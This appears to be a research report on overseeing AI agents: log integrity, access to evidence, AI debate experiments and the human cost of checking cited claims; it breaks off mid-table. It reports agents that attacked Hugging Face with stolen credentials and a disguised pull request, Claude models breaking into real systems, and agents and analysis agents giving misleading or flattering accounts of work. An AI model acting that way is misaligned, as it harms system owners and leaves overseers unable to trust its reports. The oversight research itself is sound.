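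Published tools rarely seem to offer tamper-evidence, signing or similar guarantees for their logs. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no such guarantees reported in the descriptions of the systems they compared. Without them, the operator could edit, shorten or reorder the log. This is acceptable for developers debugging their own agent, but an outside auditor would have to trust the operator. The survey covers mostly academic work, and companies may have protections they have not described.

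Standards may make the record more trustworthy. Zhao quotes a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that requires tamper-evident audit records. But the draft has no legal force, and its minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. An auditor could therefore confirm that nobody had altered the log but be unable to check who received a confidential file.

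### Who may see the evidence?

A citation is useful only to readers who can open the record. OpenAI gave METR's investigators over a thousand transcripts and attested that they were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 raw snippets of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

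A program can't match a paraphrase against a transcript, and a reader can't tell what the rewording lost. METR marked the places where it was unsure what the original meant. The public therefore has to trust METR's reading of the transcripts, and METR had to trust OpenAI's statement that they were unredacted.

Withheld evidence can also change the conclusion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR and based on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who checked every citation in the public version would probably have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring.

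Access terms varied within a few months. For a later assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators received much more data and could disclose more about redactions.

| METR's publication | What METR saw | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | Redact any non-public information |
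| Review of misalignment risks, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto publication or redact any part; it made no redactions |
| Review of automated research, November | A private risk report and extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on it |

The right to disclose redactions at least lets readers tell when a conclusion depends on evidence they can't see. But all these arrangements require the developer's cooperation. METR acknowledges that, while drafting its report on the Hugging Face investigation and negotiating redactions, it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls. It stands by its substantive claims.

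Sharing records can also benefit the developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Only while assembling material for METR did the company find a set of transcripts that its AI-assisted search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

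### Trade secrets and privacy

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. Raw reasoning can reveal how a company trains its models, and competitors could use it as training data. Transcripts can also contain users' personal data, confidential documents and working credentials. Wang and colleagues recommend restricting access, removing names, limiting how long operators keep records and disclosing only selected parts.

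They also point out that storing less data conflicts with tamper-evidence, because operators may remove what an auditor needs. A variant of the hash chain reduces this conflict by storing each entry separately and chaining only the hashes. The operator can then delete a user's data without breaking the chain, and the remaining hash shows that an entry once existed. However, readers could no longer check a citation to the deleted entry, so the operator should keep evidence for serious findings until an authorised person has checked it.

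A developer could also publish a hash of each withheld quotation with the report. If a court or regulator later obtained the quotation, it could confirm that the developer had not changed it since publication. The developer would need to add a long random number to each quotation before hashing it, or others could guess short quotations and test their guesses against the hash.

### The logging duty in Article 12

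Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. According to Zhao, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as lifts and toys, which other EU safety laws already regulate.

Zhao objects that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A system might record events automatically and still omit an email's recipient or the person who approved it. Article 12 would also not cover many agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a developer's internal tests, so its duty on high-risk systems would probably not have applied to them.

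## Do verified quotations help people judge a debate between AI systems?

An analysis agent can quote an accurate record one-sidedly. Asking it for evidence against its own conclusion helps little, because a careless or dishonest agent will do that badly too. In a debate, a second AI system argues for the opposite answer before a judge. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, assuming that telling a lie is harder than refuting one.

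In many experiments since then, debaters could quote a text that the judge could not read, and a program checked the quotations. These experiments come closest to testing whether machine-checked quotations help people judge what an AI system tells them.

### The hidden-text setup

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers take a multiple-choice question about a story and keep two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.
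2. Two debaters read the whole story, and each argues for one of the answers.
3. A program looks for every quotation in the story and marks it as verified or unverified.
4. The judge, who cannot open the story, reads the arguments and the marked quotations and chooses an answer.

Most of the stories are science fiction of about 5,000 words, from a collection of reading tests called QuALITY. Because the events are fictional, the judge can't know the answer beforehand. Researchers usually pick hard questions, which most people got wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds but careful readers got right.

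Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes one version of the marking rule. The debater, a version of Claude 2, puts each quotation between special markers. A program then checks the quotation against the story with a fairly strict text match and marks it as unverified if the match fails, even when the debater made only a harmless copying error. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations and to give no credit to text in ordinary quotation marks. Debaters could quote as much as they liked, and the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training.

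*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a more tolerant match that ignores punctuation and capitalization. This does little harm in a story, but in a log it would let "exit code -1" pass as "exit code 1". The paper also found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations, against the judges' instructions. A program that removes quotations that fail verification is therefore safer than one that only labels them.

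Marking a quotation as verified does not show that it is relevant. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a story is travelling through space. The debater assigned to argue that the motive was money quoted the grandfather's complaint that the '23 models "never were any good". A program can confirm that those words appear in the story, but a complaint about a vehicle is very weak evidence of why its owners set out.

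### The founding experiments

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired experienced writers to argue for both answers to each question and to select supporting snippets from the story. The 194 judges could open the story for only 90 seconds. They worked with the story alone, with snippets for both answers, or with snippets and arguments. Clicking on a snippet opened the story at that passage, much as a good citation in an oversight report would lead to the raw evidence.

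Quoted snippets improved judges' accuracy, but adding arguments based on them did not help further. Accuracy was 62.5 to 70.2 per cent with the story alone, 72.3 to 74.0 per cent with snippets, and 67.7 to 71.7 per cent with both snippets and arguments. The ranges reflect different ways of choosing the wrong answer. Judges also tended to prefer the answer with more snippets, perhaps because it had better evidence or because a long list of citations is persuasive in itself.

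The lack of any rebuttal might have explained the result, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments with further snippets. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 16 selected judges had up to five minutes for each judgement. They chose the correct answer 72.2 per cent of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8 per cent with only the story and snippets. The difference was not statistically significant.

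In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) then hid the story from the judges completely. Their debaters and judges were 19 people at New York University, most with experience of competitive debating. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted. Judges asked questions, stated their probabilities and decided when to stop. The judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, in which a single consultant had a 50 per cent chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

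Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges chose the right answer 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at defending wrong answers. When it did so as a consultant, it deceived judges 13 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for human consultants.

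Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage with AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and pick the most persuasive. In the main human test, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This matters for oversight because training an analysis agent on human approval could make its reports more persuasive without making them more truthful.

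Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether this would hold beyond stories, using models as judges on nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. It clearly beat having the judge answer without help only on the three tasks where the judge could not see a source article, and even there the weakest judge gained nothing. On the other tasks the benefit was small or absent. All the judges did best on the hidden-article tasks when they were given the article.

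### Why an opponent should help

A quotation check cannot detect an omission, but an opponent who knows the source can quote the missing line. In one question that Parrish and colleagues used, a machine is carrying captured people to its masters. The writer assigned to defend the wrong answer claimed that the masters were bounty hunters, quoting the machine's remark that they would be displeased if the captives arrived damaged. The quotation was real, and it could just about support that reading. But the counter-argument included the machine's explanation that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". A judge who sees both lines has little reason to believe that the masters are bounty hunters.

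In a consultancy, the judge has to ask for key evidence. Khan and colleagues examined every case in which a human judge had chosen wrongly. In 74 per cent of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant typically quoted passages that seemed to support that answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. If no contrary evidence appeared, the judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or there was none. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52 per cent of the consultancy errors in their study.

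An overseer who reads a single analysis agent's report is in much the same position as a debate judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison more generally, for anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

In 67 per cent of the debate errors that Khan and colleagues examined, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Often the story contained a line that would have settled the question, but the debater did not use it. An opponent can expose an omission only if it finds the omitted line and recognises its importance.

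### Was it the quotations, the opponent or the hidden text?

In the hidden-text experiments, the judge gets genuine quotations, hears both sides and has no other source of information. Any of these could explain the gain, and some experiments partly separate their effects.

Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations, well above its accuracy with the usual combination of both. These results fit what Parrish and colleagues found with human judges, and suggest showing an overseer the cited lines before the analysis agent's interpretation of them.

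Verified quotations are not always enough on their own. A sentence from a story usually makes sense without commentary, but an overseer would need an explanation of the message `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA` from METR's investigation, and whoever supplies it could mislead them.

Judges can do worse even when they see more quoted text. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed more new text per round than two debaters did together (402 characters against 362) and more of the story over a whole session (5.8 per cent on average against 3.5 per cent), but judges did worse with consultants. Who selected the quotations seems to have mattered more than how many there were.

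Arnesen and colleagues separated the effect of the opponent's evidence from the effect of its rebuttals. In their "double consultancy", one model argues for each answer without seeing what the other wrote, and the judge reads both sets of arguments together. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so much of debate's benefit over ordinary consultancy came from having two selections of evidence to compare.

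Other results also suggest that rebuttal adds little to judges' accuracy. Radhakrishnan's debaters never saw each other's arguments, yet a trained judge that read those arguments reached 77.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.0 per cent for one that saw only the question and the answers. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Rebuttal may matter more in training. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to win debates, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, but they saw no such improvement when they trained consultants.

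Hiding the text from judges also affects the results. A judge who starts with only a question can learn something from almost any genuine quotation, so these experiments partly measured retrieval. This probably explains why debate lost most of its advantage over direct answering when Kenton's judges could see everything the debaters saw.

None of these experiments varied all three factors separately with human judges. Together, they suggest that when the judge cannot read the source, most of the gain comes from genuine quotations that both sides select.

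### Contested claims

Unlike people judging a debate about a fictional story, an overseer may well have an opinion to defend. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims, for example about cloth masks, before and after a session of about 11 minutes with GPT-4o. In both debate and consultancy, the model argued from reference sources and cited them.

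Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4 per cent before, 60.0 after). The citations did not protect people from a misleading consultant. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3 per cent of the time when the consultant argued against it. The advantage of debate was largest for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

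Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave the debaters no hidden source. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments. In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with consultancy.

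An opponent can therefore help even without privileged quotations. But the debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve. Its score of 57.6 per cent is still poor for a question with two answers. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

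### Code and logic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate with a judge that could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic (a second copy of that model) could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic.

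The same researchers' post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports how often the judge did some checking of its own in cases it judged correctly. The table lists these rates alongside debate's gain in macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
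| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Without the later rebuttals, judges reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases.

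In one successful case, the critic's objection helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program had to construct a tree, a branching structure of *n* points, with branch sizes that add up to a given total *s*. It rejected totals as impossible only if *s* was smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without the critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case that would fail. The judge then worked through *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

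In one failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong answer for *n* = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that listed a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. If the judge had been required to quote the line of code it relied on, a simple text match would have exposed the mistake. A citation requirement may therefore be useful for model judges as well as for the reports they assess.

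Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tries to verify the criticism. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. Still, the finding matters for citations because an objection that points to checkable evidence is of little use to a judge who only summarises the objection.

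### From stories to transcripts

A story is far shorter than a set of transcripts. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, 3.5 per cent of a story came to about 970 characters. Quoting the same amount would cover less than 0.002 per cent of the 13-million-token run that Transect analysed. The debaters had read the entire story, whereas a single analysis agent in METR's investigation could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts. If debaters often missed the best line in a 5,000-word story, they will probably miss many more in transcripts that run to millions of words.

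Two copies of the same model may also overlook the same evidence. Assigning them opposite sides should still help when the problem is that they interpret the evidence too charitably. METR's second analysis agent, which reviewed the disguised pull request, was free to agree with the first and made the account even milder. A debater assigned to argue that the request was deceptive would have had a reason to quote the stolen credentials and the harmless-sounding title together.

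The text of a story is also fixed and written by neither debater, whereas a transcript contains statements by the agent under investigation, which may be false. A judge who sees "verified" beside "All tests passed" could easily think the tests had passed, so "found in the log" would be a better label. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when the evidence is true, a debater can manipulate the judge's interpretation by how they frame it.

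The experiments used questions with a known answer and one plausible alternative. An investigation may have several possible answers, or the record may not settle the matter. For example, the remark about suspicion by METR's agent could have referred to people or to software. The overseer should be able to leave such a debate undecided. In Khan's experiment, excluding human judgements made with less than 75 per cent confidence left 65 per cent of the questions and raised accuracy in debates without judge interaction to 94 per cent.

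The opponent's task in a debate also has to include arguing that the report leaves out something the overseer needs, and quoting the missing line. In the constructed log, the corrected report truthfully described the tests of one module but omitted the instruction to run the full suite. An opponent that could only dispute the report's claims would find nothing wrong.

The comparison with consultancy may also exaggerate the benefit, because an analysis agent is not normally told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which the model argued for the answer it had chosen. Judges mostly agreed with the model when it had no opponent, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent was added, they rejected far more of the model's wrong answers but also more of its right ones. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate overall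 without the opponent.

An opponent could lower a judge's accuracy and still be worth having. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong. Without an opponent, the judge rejects 20 per cent of the wrong claims and 2 per cent of the right ones, catching 10 errors and raising 19 false alarms. With an opponent, the judge rejects 60 per cent of the wrong claims and 10 per cent of the right ones, catching 30 errors and raising 95 false alarms. The judge makes more mistakes in total but misses 20 wrong claims instead of 40, which could be a good trade-off for an overseer looking for serious misconduct.

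The reason to try debate on transcripts is that the alternatives are also weak. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that judging an autonomous agent's full output directly would be very difficult even for an expert. Elasky and colleagues plan to test debates about long runs by coding agents, where a critic might point to undocumented edits or attempts at a cover-up. Planting misconduct in the transcripts would give such a test known answers. Researchers could then separately measure the effects of giving the judge quotations, an opponent's account and access to the transcript.

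## How much checking can people do?

Even with a debate, somebody has to read the quotations that both sides select. The same goes for any report with citations. A program can confirm that the quotations exist, but people still have to check at least some of the claims against them.

The analysis agents in METR's investigation wrote well over a thousand pages. If each page contains ten claims and each claim takes two minutes to check, one person would need roughly 333 hours to check a thousand pages. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, which at eight hours a day is 144 hours for the whole team, and they had much else to do. The ten claims and two minutes are assumptions, but several studies have measured how long people take to check what an AI system tells them.

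### How long does one check take?

People check claims fastest when they compare a short fact with a short text. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place. People who saw only the three most relevant paragraphs took 33.0 seconds on average to reach a correct judgement, compared with 45.8 seconds for those who had the full article.

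Claims about the wider world take longer to check. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three professional annotators each judged 1,952 claims from AI-written answers. They looked through up to ten web pages per claim and recorded the passage that settled it. The work took 294 hours, or about three minutes per judgement.

Checking an agent's answer can take longer still. In an experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people judged a web-browsing agent's answers using its trace, a record of its steps with screenshots. They took almost four minutes per answer, under a loose limit of five. Checking a single claim in an AI-written research report can take hours, according to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026).

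The table applies these times to the 10,000 claims in the estimate.

| What people checked | Time per check | Time for 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| A fact from a news article, with the relevant paragraphs | 33 seconds | 92 hours |
| The same, with the full article | 46 seconds | 127 hours |
| A claim against up to ten web pages | 3 minutes | 500 hours |
| A browsing agent's answer, with its trace | 3.9 minutes | 650 hours |

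Two minutes is therefore a reasonable guess for how long it takes to check a simple claim with a good citation. It is probably too low for many claims about what agents did, because log lines are harder to read than news articles and often make sense only when read with other parts of the record.

People who take the time to check a claim can still misjudge it. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims from reports on questions the specialists had proposed themselves. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of those tests contained a planted error. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, yet they judged only 60.8 per cent of the test claims correctly. They must have misjudged at least about a quarter of the claims with planted errors, even if they also got every sound test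 claim wrong.

The experts did much better when AI systems proposed verdicts with evidence and they only had to settle disagreements. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, their accuracy on the hidden tests reached 90.9 per cent. Some of this gain may come from the better systems or from seeing the same claims again. Still, the result suggests that experts are better at judging evidence they are given than at finding it themselves, which is encouraging for a citation requirement.

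Errors also take time to resolve after someone finds them. Yang and colleagues studied 286 cases in which a developer challenged a coding agent's false or unsupported claim. After the challenge, the agent's responses and tool runs took 12.71 minutes on average, with a median of 5.57 minutes and more than 32 minutes in a tenth of cases. These figures exclude the developer's own reading, thinking and testing. The developer typically had to send three more messages.

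### How often do people open the sources?

In everyday searches, people almost never check the sources cited in AI-written summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. When a results page had an AI-written summary at the top, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1 per cent of visits. Most of these searches presumably had low stakes, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an overseer would check.

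People check somewhat more when a study asks them to evaluate the answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but did not mention the references. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of each chatbot's references. They hovered over about 22 per cent of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12 per cent, the highest rates for any of the chatbots. They were still satisfied with most of the answers.

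In a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants saw an AI system's verdict on a claim and decided whether to accept it. They could open each of two passages of evidence with one click. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64 per cent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. *Show me the evidence* (2026), the paper on this experiment, contrasts this with an earlier question-answering study, in which people clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

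These studies measured different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. A plausible reason Warren's participants differed so much from the others is that checking was their whole task, and their evidence was short, selected in advance and close at hand. Overseers would be in much the same position with twenty claims to check, but not with ten thousand, however conscientious they were.

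Developers who work with agents every week already find it hard to check everything the agents produce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of these developers in July and August 2025, including 12 from one large technology company. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never read its reasoning unprompted. They did most of their checking afterwards. One said of code for serious projects, "I read every single line." Others said that agents generated a very large amount of code, that it was hard to understand because they had not written it, and that they felt they had to review everything again after each fix.

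Many participants therefore relied on shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and some judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Relying on the plan is risky because, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, the further an agent departs from its plan, the more its report tends to resemble the plan. The interviews can't show how common these habits are, but the participants were experienced and worked for well-resourced organisations, so other users may well check less.

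### Do citations improve accuracy or only confidence?

Citations may influence people even if they don't open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned them to see zero, one or five citations. Some saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw unrelated citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

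People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were unrelated, although relevant citations raised trust further. One citation raised trust as much as five. People hovered over a citation, which revealed its web address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (about 10%). When they did so and the citation was unrelated, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations, so a quick check was apparently enough to remove the undue trust. People who checked also gave lower ratings in general, perhaps because they were already suspicious.

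Trust in an answer is harmless if it matches the answer's quality. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured whether it does. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

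The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answers without sources, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the citations. It does show how differently the physicians behaved depending on what they thought of the sources:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the right answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
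| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and questions may be harder when a wrong answer looks well supported. But these physicians were experts who had looked at the sources, and they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the wrong one. Persuading overseers to open every citation would therefore not be enough, because they also need to recognise evidence that is on topic but doesn't fully support the claim.

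### Three studies of people overseeing an agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied these problems using an agent's own record. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, a system in which people supervise an agent that browses the web. It lists and summarizes the agent's steps and links many of them to screenshots.

In the opening study, participants ran several tasks at once and stepped in when they saw fit. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket price, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. The estimate was in the record, but participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

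The researchers then compared three shorter displays, with the full record still available. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A "citation" display briefly explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, also with links to screenshots.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Average time per answer |
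|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". The specification probably helped because it gave people criteria they had not thought of. One participant praised the specification for showing what the agent could not find.

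For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the full record, so that clicking on a requirement took the reader to the step and screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Their accuracy was 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole gain came from accepting two more right answers.

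The new display did save time. Participants took 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. But it also made them more confident in their mistakes. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers had based them on the agent's own account, so they also appeared beside requirements it wrongly claimed to have met. In an oversight report, a tick should mean that something other than the agent has confirmed the claim.

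### Making each check cheaper

Several designs reduce the time a reader spends looking for evidence. Experiments have measured the time saved and the effect on error detection for four of them.

In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlights the key facts in a question and the places in its answer that use them. Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions with or without the highlights.

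**Evidence beside the claim.** Irons and colleagues tested this design in an experiment, with three paragraphs as the evidence. They also tested a panel in which a language model explained why the answer was right.

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) has a language model write a placeholder, such as the name of a field in a table, instead of a number. Software fills in the value, and a reader who hovers over it sees which field it came from. Sixty people looked for errors in summaries of basketball games, with and without this feature.

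**Links to the exact step.** This is the final display from the studies of Magentic-UI.

| Design | Change in time per check | Errors caught without it | Errors caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted spans | −24% | 72% | 55% |
| Three relevant paragraphs instead of the full article | −28% | about 74% | about 81% |
| AI explanation instead of the full article | −45% | about 74% | about 40% |
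| Symbolic references | −20% | No difference | No difference |
| Links to the exact step | −5% | 54% | 54% |

The percentages for Irons and colleagues follow from their published averages, given that about 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. In the table, the designs that only helped people find the evidence saved time without making them miss more errors. The AI explanation saved the most time, but people given it missed well over half of the errors. It was written to justify the answer, as an analysis agent's explanation usually is. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had already found a similar pattern, in which explanations were faster to use than retrieved passages, but people did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help at all.

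Highlights had a similar effect to explanations, even though they seem to be a way of finding evidence. Perhaps readers took them as a sign that the model had used the facts properly. The students with highlights also rejected fewer correct answers. If 50 of 1,000 claims were wrong, then at the measured rates people with highlights would raise 147 false alarms instead of 201 but miss 23 wrong claims instead of 14. That trade-off may suit some purposes, but it is a bad one for an overseer looking for misconduct.

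For answers that summarised or combined several parts of an article, people did best with the full text, though its advantage over three selected paragraphs could be due to chance. Many claims about an agent's conduct also summarise or combine several parts of a record. The safest display would therefore show the cited lines beside the claim, with the surrounding record one click away and the analysis agent's explanation hidden until the reader has formed a view.

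Programs can also do the mechanical checks before a person starts. *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes a system for monitoring housing guarantees in South Korea. Its language model may use only facts from a fixed record with separate fields for items such as the forecast and the period. A program then checks the numbers, units, dates and direction of change in the draft, so analysts can concentrate on the judgement. Fifty-one practitioners mostly rated the reports as useful, but their ratings don't measure how much time the system saved.

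The largest measured time saving comes from reviews of scientific papers. *FactReview* (2026) links a paper's claims to evidence and runs the paper's code where it can. Ten graduate students with reviewing experience found 5.6 known issues per paper in 95.6 minutes without a report, 7.1 in 33.7 minutes with a general coding agent's report, and 9.4 in 24.8 minutes with FactReview's report. However, FactReview had already found many of these issues, so the result shows how quickly people can confirm its findings more than how well they notice what it missed.

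### How to spend a limited budget

The largest time saving in the table that did not reduce error detection was 28 per cent, which would cut the original 333 hours to 240. The overseer still has to choose which claims to check. A sensible approach is to check all high-stakes claims and a random sample of the rest.

High-stakes claims are those that would change the overseer's decision if they were wrong, such as "The agent did not use the stolen credentials". The overseer should define this group by the kind of conduct involved, rather than let the analysis agent decide which claims belong in it. The agent that described the disguised pull request for METR did so charitably, and a similar agent might well classify its claims about such an episode as routine. Software can flag some kinds of conduct directly in the transcripts, such as the use of credentials or changes to a log, and the overseer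 can then check every claim about those passages.

For the other claims, the overseer can rule out a high error rate by checking a small random sample. If 59 randomly chosen claims are all sound, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the claims are wrong, by the same reasoning as for clean transcripts. Checking 59 claims at three minutes each takes about three hours, whether the report has 1,000 claims or 10,000.

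That figure assumes the checker never misses an error. If checkers catch 74 per cent of errors, as readers of full articles did, they need 80 checks that find no error for the same assurance. If they catch 54 per cent, as participants in the final Magentic-UI study did, they need 110. Overseers can measure their own rate by mixing in claims they know to be wrong, as Huang and colleagues did. This may also keep checkers alert during long runs of correct claims.

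Here is how three people might each spend a 40-hour week on the report with 10,000 claims. All the numbers except the three minutes are invented.

| Task | Claims | Minutes per claim | Hours |
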